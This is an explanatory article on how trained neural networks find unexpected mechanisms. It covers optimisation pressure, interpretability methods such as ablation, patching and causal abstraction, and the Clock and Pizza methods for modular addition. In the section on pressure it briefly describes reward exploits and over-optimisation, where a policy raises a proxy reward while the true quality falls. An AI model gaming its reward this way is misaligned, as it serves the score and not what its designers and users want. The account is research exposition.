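# Non-obvious solutions found by neural networks under strong optimisation pressure

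## What is a non-obvious solution, and what is optimisation pressure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers decide how the numbers fit together and how to score the network's answers, and an automatic procedure called training then changes the numbers until the score is good. Nobody writes the method the finished network uses to reach its answers. When researchers take trained networks apart, they sometimes find textbook procedures and sometimes find methods no engineer would have chosen, such as adding two numbers by rotating points on circles. Other kinds of automatic search have produced similar surprises, such as a chip that artificial evolution shaped to tell two tones apart.

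### Networks and training

The basic part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. The weights and bias are called parameters and stay fixed after training, while the outputs, called activations, change with the input. Networks stack units in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Without the ReLU's bend at zero, or a bend in some other function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

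Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 4 and 1 was 3. The unit gave 2, so its squared error is 1. The slope of that error is −8 for the first weight, −2 for the second and −2 for the bias. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.58 and −0.98 and the bias becomes 1.02. The unit now outputs 2.36, and the error has dropped from 1 to about 0.41. Training a large network repeats this step for billions of parameters over many examples. The loss measures only how wrong the network's answers are, so it doesn't specify how the network should produce them.

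Reinforcement learning is used when nobody supplies the right answer but attempts can be scored. The network, called a "policy", tries an action, such as a chess move or a paragraph of text, and receives a reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. For language models, the reward often comes from a second network, called a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe reward models as predictors of which of two responses a person will prefer.

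### Inside a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each later layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it.

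Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. For each position, an attention head works out how much weight to give to the other positions it can see, and brings in a mixture of information from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, or feedforward layer, consists of units like the one above. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) explain that attention moves information from one token's stream into another's, while the feedforward layer handles each token separately.

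At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and predicts the token with the highest logit. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", an attention head might carry information about "France" to the final position, and an MLP layer might then add something that raises the logit for "Paris" above the rest. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether a given network works this way.

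### Behaviour, mechanism and the reference point

A network's behaviour is the set of answers it gives to inputs, and its mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that produces those answers. Two programs can add numbers from 0 to 99 by different mechanisms, one by looking up the sum in a table of all 10,000 sums and the other by adding digit by digit and carrying. They give the same answers within that range, but only the second can add three-digit numbers. Neural networks can also reach equally accurate answers by different mechanisms. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* describes networks that add numbers on a clock face by what researchers call "clock" and "pizza" methods.

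A non-obvious solution is a mechanism that solves the task but differs from what a competent person would have written or predicted beforehand. This definition depends on human expectations, and it is hard to see how it could avoid that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) points out that a solution may look obvious to a human and yet be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. People give little credit for answers they find without effort. A solution can also seem strange to a person but be natural for a network. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition, told Quanta Magazine that its trigonometric method makes a lot of sense "if you're built out of linear algebra". Multiplying by fixed numbers and adding is easy for a network, while carrying a digit, which children learn early, may not be.

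Whether a solution is non-obvious depends on when it is judged as well as who judges it. Once somebody has published a strange mechanism and explained why it works, the next competent engineer will predict it, so strictly by the definition it stops being non-obvious. The fair reference is what engineers expected before anyone examined the network. An engineer might also predict a solution they would never write, such as a network memorising a table of 10,000 sums. A mechanism that engineers would neither write nor predict is a better example than one they would predict but not write.

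### Optimisation pressure in bits

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search process has selected for a high score. Yudkowsky's essay gives the usual measure, which requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how common each would be without optimisation. If p is the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation pressure is log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of landing on the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, which is 2 bits because 2 in 8 are as good or better. A one-in-a-million result corresponds to 19.9 bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates applies 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates needed.

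Work on language models mostly uses a quantity related to this count, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For picking the best of n samples, Gao and colleagues use the formula KL = ln n − (n−1)/n. With n = 1,024 it gives 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits. (A nat is the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) The result is less than 10 bits because the best of 1,024 samples falls outside the top 1/1,024 of all possible candidates a little over a third of the time.

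Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat a cap on this divergence as a constraint on "optimization pressure". They prove that, in a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a KL cap of K nats allows average quality to rise by at most σ√(2K). Doubling that limit requires a cap four times as large. The amount of preference data sets a second limit, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of that amount, and beyond it extra pressure gains nothing. When they optimised against real reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the results were consistent with the same model of optimisation as choosing among independent random draws.

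Gradient descent fits the picture less well because it has no pool of candidates. Each step starts where the last one ended and uses the slope of the loss to choose a direction. We can still estimate how many random draws it would take to match the result. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimated that the chance of random initial weights behaving almost exactly like the trained model, to within 0.01 nats of KL divergence, was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits.

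That number is best read as a rough upper bound. It depends on the distribution the random weights are drawn from and on the 0.01 cutoff. It is also based only on networks that behave like this one, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would include every network that scores at least as well, which must be a larger set. The estimator also tends to underestimate the size of the target region, which raises the number of bits. Scherlis and Belrose improved on an earlier method, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

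These difficulties stem from the choice of baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asked what "a million random tries" means, and one reply to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Any useful language model embodies an enormous number of bits of optimisation when measured from random weights, but the same network may be only a few nats away from the model as it was before a round of reinforcement learning.

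Even with an agreed baseline, different methods use different amounts of KL divergence to achieve similar results. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the score and to overshoot. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. They concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing amounts of optimisation across algorithms, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same gap between the two methods. Bits are therefore an exact measure for selection from a pool and an informative one within a single training method, but only a loose one across methods.

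### What pressure is not

Longer training is different from stronger pressure. A run can continue for a million steps without improving the score, in which case the extra steps have selected for nothing more. Longer training can also change the mechanism when the loss on the training examples is already close to zero. Quanta Magazine reports that a member of an OpenAI team went on holiday and forgot to stop training a small network on modular addition. Its training loss was already near zero, but with more steps it suddenly became accurate on examples it had not been trained on. Researchers call this grokking and attribute it partly to regularisation, a pressure towards less complex networks that continues after the errors have nearly vanished.

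A limit on size works differently again, because it removes candidates before the search begins. Choosing the best of 1,024 networks applies 10 bits of selection whether each network has ten parameters or ten billion. A tight limit may still produce odd mechanisms because the ordinary method does not fit within it.

A reward exploit is a strategy that earns a high score without doing what the designer of the score wanted. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against smaller imitations of it. The gold score at first rose with the imitation's score, but later fell. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation as this second regime, in which increasing the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Strong optimisation pressure makes a network more likely to find a rare loophole, though it can find a common one under very little pressure. A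 non-obvious solution need not be an exploit, since a network that adds by rotation, for example, still performs addition.

### Search and design

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) offers an influential explanation of why search might produce unfamiliar mechanisms. Flint describes design as alternating between construction and factorisation. For example, a programmer writes a long, tangled function that works, then splits it into pieces, each with a short description of what it does, so they can remember the descriptions and forget the details. Design therefore produces both an artefact and a simple, accurate "story" about it. Search consists only of construction and evaluation, so it produces the artefact without the story. In gradient descent, evaluation means computing the loss and its slope, and construction means adjusting the parameters.

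Flint illustrates the drawback with sorting. Suppose a network correctly sorts every list of integers that anyone tries. However many tests it passes, they don't guarantee that it can sort lists longer than the longest one tested, or integers larger than the largest one tested. Before trusting the network with lives, Flint would want to decompose it and write down what each part does, which a person who writes a sorting program knows from the start.

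The essay also argues that the artefacts themselves will be unwieldy. Most syntactically valid programs are spaghetti code, and most networks that an architecture can represent are presumably no better organised. A process that never selects for comprehensibility should therefore produce something hard to understand. *Search versus design* adds that a short description isn't necessarily simple for a person. The definition of a ring in abstract algebra is brief but takes training to grasp, while people easily follow complicated social situations. Even a search that favoured short descriptions might therefore return something hard to read.

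The main objection to the counting argument in the replies to Flint comes from biology. Natural selection doesn't select for designs that humans can understand, yet animals have bones for structure, muscles for pulling and a tube for food. Biological systems are modular at several scales. One reply suggested that search may favour modules because changing one part of a modular system leaves the others mostly unaffected, which makes further search easier. Its writer expected the same of deep learning. *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* discusses a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. The reviewer used to argue that there was no reason to expect human-intelligible structure in organisms or in deep neural networks, but gave up that position partly because of Alon's book.

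The objection seriously weakens the claim that search produces tangled designs by default, because training does not sample evenly from all the networks an architecture can represent. It does not weaken the other half of the contrast. Flint accepted the point about modularity but replied that parts are not enough without an account of what they do, which is why biologists are still working out how trees function after centuries of study. Another commenter argued from the opposite side that a pile of smartphones would have baffled Isaac Newton even though they were designed. Flint agreed that the phones alone would not help Newton much, but thought he could learn how they work if they came with documentation. A trained network comes with no documentation, so anyone who wants it has to write it afterwards from the weights and activations.

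## How do researchers work out what a trained network computes?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn these numbers into an algorithm a person can follow. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that observe a network without changing it and those that alter something inside it to see what happens. Researchers usually start with observation because it takes less work, but only intervention can show that the network depends on what they have found.

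### Reading weights and activations

A single weight means little by itself, so researchers rewrite groups of weights in terms of patterns they suspect the network uses. Suppose a network takes a number from 0 to 7, and the weights from those eight inputs to one unit are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. These are the heights of a wave that completes one cycle in eight steps, so a single frequency describes all eight weights. The Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of such waves, so finding waves proves nothing by itself. But a random list needs nearly all the frequencies, so a list that needs only one has a regularity worth explaining.

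Researchers who apply a Fourier transform to a network's weights are guessing that waves are a useful way to describe them. A unit that responds only to the input 3 might have the weights 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. That list is as simple as a wave, but its Fourier transform contains every frequency in roughly equal measure and looks like noise.

A linear probe works on activations instead. The researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the activations of one layer and fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the label. If a probe can separate positive from negative film reviews, the layer contains information about sentiment. However, later layers may not use that information, and it may not be a result of training. In an experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with some success from a language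 model whose weights were entirely random. This is possible because a random network's activations still contain information about the words in its input. As a basic remedy, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the results.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes an activation, and patching replaces it with one from another input. For example, a tiny network might choose between "Paris" and "Stockholm". Its margin, the logit for Paris minus the logit for Stockholm, is 2A + 0.4B − 2, where A and B are the activations of two units. A is 2 when the question is about France and 0 when it is about Sweden. B is 2.5 for both. The margin is therefore 3 for France and −1 for Sweden, so the network answers both questions correctly. The table shows the effects of ablation and patching on the question about France.

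| Change | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Paris |
| Set A to zero | −1 | Stockholm |
| Copy A from the Sweden question | −1 | Stockholm |
| Set B to zero | 2 | Paris |
| Copy B from the Sweden question | 3 | Paris |

Setting B to zero cuts the margin by a third. But copying B from the other question changes nothing, which shows that B carries no information about which country the question concerns.

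Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was choosing between two capitals. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin between the two by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values hardly varied between questions. The zeroing test alone would have led many researchers to report a circuit for capitals.

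Yavuz also followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a larger model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar", the final answer, to "Simba", the intermediate step. In each of three small models, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. The models then preferred that step in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* riddle, between four and eight neurons were enough to flip the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. Copying activations from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the margin in favour of the final answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.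 The experiment shows that the group affects the answer, but it gives little reason to identify those particular 12 neurons as the mechanism.

Ablation can also miss a part that matters, since other components sometimes take over when it is gone.

### Choosing the parts

Before patching, researchers must choose which parts of the network to patch. Single neurons are often poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. One disputed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

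A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn a dictionary of those directions. It takes a vector of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a learned direction. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many features at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

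Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that by mid-2024 such dictionaries worked on models with billions of parameters. They also describe the method's known faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random starting point. *The Dead Salmons* reports that sparse autoencoders have produced apparently meaningful features from random transformers, so a sensible name for a feature does not show that the network learned it.

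An attribution graph connects features into a path from the prompt to the answer. Researchers first replace the network's MLP layers with sparse stand-ins that predict each layer's output from its input. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits, and discard the weak links. In the earlier example, a "France" feature might feed a "Paris" feature, which raises the logit for "Paris". The graph describes the modified network on that one prompt, and includes whatever the sparse features fail to reconstruct as unexplained error. Researchers have to patch the original network to find out whether it works the same way.

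Dictionaries describe activations but not how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be necessary for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a simple piece of a weight matrix as a pair of directions, v for reading and u for writing. The piece measures how much of v its input contains and adds that amount of u to the output. With v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), an input of (3, 1) gives a reading of 4 and an output of (8, 0).

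An early version of this method, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, largely separated the known mechanisms in toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some of them together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a small language model, including its attention layers, which had been difficult to analyse with dictionary methods. The resulting pieces are still simple only by the researchers' chosen definition. The method also splits a mechanism that needs several reading and writing directions into fragments, which a separate clustering step has to recombine.

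### From a regularity to a tested mechanism

A regularity becomes good evidence for a mechanism when it leads to predictions that could fail. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 13, in which totals wrap round after 12 as hours do on a clock. Its weights from the input numbers contain a single wave that completes five cycles over the 13 numbers. A researcher might guess that the network places each number n on a circle, 5n/13 of a turn from the start, and adds numbers by adding their angles. If so, turning the internal point by another 5/13 of a turn should raise the answer by one.

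The same guess also predicts which mistakes the network will make. On this circle the neighbours of 6 are 1 and 11, so a slightly noisy network that gets 2 + 4 wrong should usually answer 1 or 11. A network that counted upwards would be more likely to answer 5 or 7. An incorrect guess is unlikely to pass this test by chance, because training selects for right answers and not for any particular pattern of wrong ones.

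Another test is to write the supposed mechanism as ordinary code and substitute it for the part of the network it is meant to explain. If the loss is 0.1 with the original part, 2.1 without it and 0.3 with the code, the code recovers 90% of what the part contributed. The code can then reproduce most of the part's effect on the inputs tested, but the original part may work differently, since a table of sums and a carrying procedure can give identical answers to addition problems. The missing 10% might be noise or a second mechanism. A stricter test, used in work on very small networks, is to predict a network's accuracy from the explanation without running the network.

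Causal abstraction makes the intervention test formal. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a program with intermediate variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same swap in the program and the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious program compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on one input and replaces the value in the part matched to the first comparison with the value from another input. The network should then give the same answer as the program does after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two answers match.

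Earlier work by Geiger and others had failed to find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, even though the network used the algorithm psychologists had proposed. The researchers found them once they rotated the space of activations, so that each variable could correspond to a direction shared among many neurons.

### When several explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average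 of 536 ways to label the units with logic gates that fitted the activations, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked from the algorithm to the network. They tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates, looking for places in the network where each had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such matches, with some for both algorithms. In further networks, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

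XOR is unusually easy to explain in several rival ways because it has only four possible inputs, so a label has to sort only four clusters of activations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logic gates a network was trained on from one to four, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some out. They still found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a classifier for handwritten digits, though those layers were as small as the networks trained on gates.

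Larger models provide less direct evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model from resampled data can overlap very little. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar changes when researchers swap their examples for equivalent ones. This instability might come from too little data or crude estimates, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, so it doesn't prove that several explanations are equally right. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different reasonable choices of analysis produced rival circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, and therefore not just different descriptions of one circuit.

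The step that matches variables to parts of the network has a deeper problem. The rotation that worked for the matching-pairs network is a linear map, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a limit such as linearity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in order. Since each layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate whatever variable the algorithm calls for and write back a state that produces the required answer, so a researcher can credit the network with a calculation that the map performs.

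Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They studied language models that had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a flexible neural network as the map, they reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. The flexible maps failed on test sentences containing names that were not used to fit them.

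That failure supports the reply from Geiger and colleagues. They accept the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that this claim explains little unless it predicts what the network will do on new inputs, and that a contrived map is unlikely to do so. They cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a good standard, but it doesn't settle how flexible the map may be. In some experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even a linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have been supplying part of the answer.

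Méloux and colleagues discuss a more permissive view, that several explanations are acceptable if each allows prediction and control. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but give the same predictions. This view may satisfy an engineer who wants to steer a model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a network found a strange method or a textbook one, because two explanations can be equally useful for control and still differ on which kind of method the network uses.

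Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a mechanism without first stating what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, which they assume leaves the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation turns one's activations into the other's. If networks A and B share a mechanism, a variant of A should be no closer to A than B is. The score is 1 when the variant and B are closer to A equally often, and 0 when the variant is always closer.

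To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and based 100 networks on each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. Networks with the same program scored high. Comparisons between different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. On a sentence-completion task like the one with the mango, two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, averaged 0.13 against each other and 0.73 and 0.92 within each family. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

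The test still depends on the older methods, because researchers must know which parts of a language model are irrelevant before making the variants. It also compares activations only linearly. It could help researchers study non-obvious solutions by comparing a trained network with one built to use the textbook method. A low score would suggest that the trained network uses an unfamiliar mechanism, even if no one had described it yet.

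### The bias towards familiar structure

For most of these methods, researchers first choose what to look for, such as waves, neurons, directions, logic gates or pairs of reading and writing directions. A mechanism is hard to recognise if describing it in the chosen terms takes a small contribution from every one of them. Researchers who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the matching-pairs network did not compare pairs. Geiger and colleagues also describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A method that looks for a separate direction for each variable would miss the position.

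They add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that none exist, because most searches used linear tools.

More flexible tools do not remove the bias towards familiar mechanisms. The results of Sutter and colleagues imply that researchers using a flexible enough map will find a textbook algorithm even in a network that does something else, or nothing at all. Researchers can dismiss an unfamiliar mechanism as noise if their search is too narrow, or mistake it for a familiar one if it is too broad. They may also prefer to publish surprising mechanisms, which would bias the published record in the opposite direction. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often networks use strange methods.

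Researchers can partly check an explanation by ablating whatever it treats as noise, such as the frequencies outside the few that stood out or the part of an activation that a dictionary failed to reconstruct. If accuracy stays the same, what they removed was probably unimportant on those inputs. If accuracy falls more than it does under random changes of the same size, the network is probably using something that nobody has described.

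## How do small networks solve modular addition?

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and taking the remainder after dividing by a modulus p, so 8 + 6 mod 12 is 2. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract p if the total reached p, or, more crudely, look up the answer in a table of all p² sums. Small networks trained on this task usually learn to do it in other ways, which researchers have worked out in unusual detail.

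A network has less information than a programmer would, because it receives each number as a separate symbol. Nothing in its input shows that 5 and 6 are neighbours or that 100 is large. It can memorise the sums it trains on, but to solve the others it has to learn a method from regularities in the training sums.

### The Clock method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units on addition modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfectly accurate on the others too, an example of grokking.

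The trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number n is kn/113 of a turn from the starting point, at an angle of wn, where w = 2πk/113. The network adds a and b as follows.

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the angle w(a + b). The identities are cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
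3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these values over all the circles.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the highest logit goes to the c that equals a + b mod 113. Adding 113 to the total rotates the point through k full turns, back to where it was, so the network gets the right answer without a step that checks whether the total has reached 113.

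*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock because people add hours in a similar way, though the network needs several clocks rather than one. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score −1.97, because neighbouring numbers are far apart on most of these circles.

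### Evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic patterns inside the network. A Fourier transform of the embedding showed substantial weight on only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five. The attention weights and MLP activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs a and b changed.

They then looked at the weights from the MLP units to the logits. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Each pattern has a matching direction in the MLP's activations. If the network uses the Clock, the activations along these directions should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

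The third line of evidence comes from single units. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula made of sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, and products of pairs of these terms, explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation. The output weights of each of these units contained the same frequency as its formula.

Finally, they removed parts of the network's computation and measured the effect on the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Restricting the MLP's output to the ten directions halved the loss. Keeping only what lay outside them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer equal probability. This is the most convincing of the four pieces of evidence, because it makes a second method in the discarded parts unlikely.

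*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives pictures of a and b and draws the picture of their sum.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present after the MLP layer, but not how the layer computed them. A ReLU unit adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, so it isn't obvious how a layer of these units could multiply.

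### The Pizza method

Zhong and colleagues found a method that needs no multiplication. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some of them with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. The MLP in such a network receives only the average of the two embeddings. On each circle, that average is the midpoint between the two numbers, and its coordinates are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

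(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. These lines divide the circle into thin slices, which is why the method is called the Pizza. To find the answer, the network must double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

Absolute values can do both jobs. Let t = w(a + b)/2. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| equals cos 2t at every multiple of 45° and is never more than 0.17 away from it. The network can thus take the size of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate, subtract the size of its vertical coordinate, and get roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the corresponding sine. Two ReLU units are enough for each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights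 then finish the job as in the Clock, and the contribution to the logit for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine.

The sum 1 + 4 modulo 7 illustrates both the problem and the remedy. Here w = 2πk/7, the numbers differ by 3, and the answer is 5. The extra factor is 0.22 at k = 1 and 0.90 at k = 2. The table gives each circle's contribution to the logits.

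| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0 or 3 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| 1 or 2 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

With the first circle alone, the right answer leads by only 0.08, while a Clock with the same circle would give it a lead of 0.38. Adding the second circle raises the Pizza's lead to 0.76. The second circle is also weak for some inputs. When the two numbers differ by 2, its factor drops to 0.22, but the first circle's factor is 0.62. A network with several circles can therefore rely on some of them for inputs where others are weak.

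The trained networks behaved as the formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of a constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while a network with ordinary attention kept its perfect accuracy. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's single-circle logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

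### What decides which method appears

Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice between the Clock and the Pizza mainly to attention. The Clock needs to multiply inputs, and an attention head can effectively do this because one input can set the weight that the head gives to another. They varied an "attention rate" from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks mostly learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

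However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. The test was strict because it required the embedding's main directions to be nearly pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. The figures show that the tidy versions of the Clock and the Pizza were in the minority, but not that most networks use some unrelated method.

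Attention may also matter less than this account implies. Zhong and colleagues divided the correct logit's variation among pairs of numbers with the same difference by its overall variation. The ratio was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks with separate first-layer weights for the two numbers scored between 0.976 and 0.990 under each of several learning rules. The mathematics of the MLP layer may explain these results.

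### How the MLP doubles an angle

Trained networks use dozens of units for each circle, so the formula with absolute values is a simplification. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found how these units work together by studying 151 constant-attention transformers trained modulo 59. Each unit measures how far the midpoint lies in one direction, φ. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, the unit's activation is ReLU(cos(t − φ)), where t is again the half-angle w(a + b)/2. The unit's effect on the logit for c is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ), so the angle in its output weights is twice the angle in its input weights.

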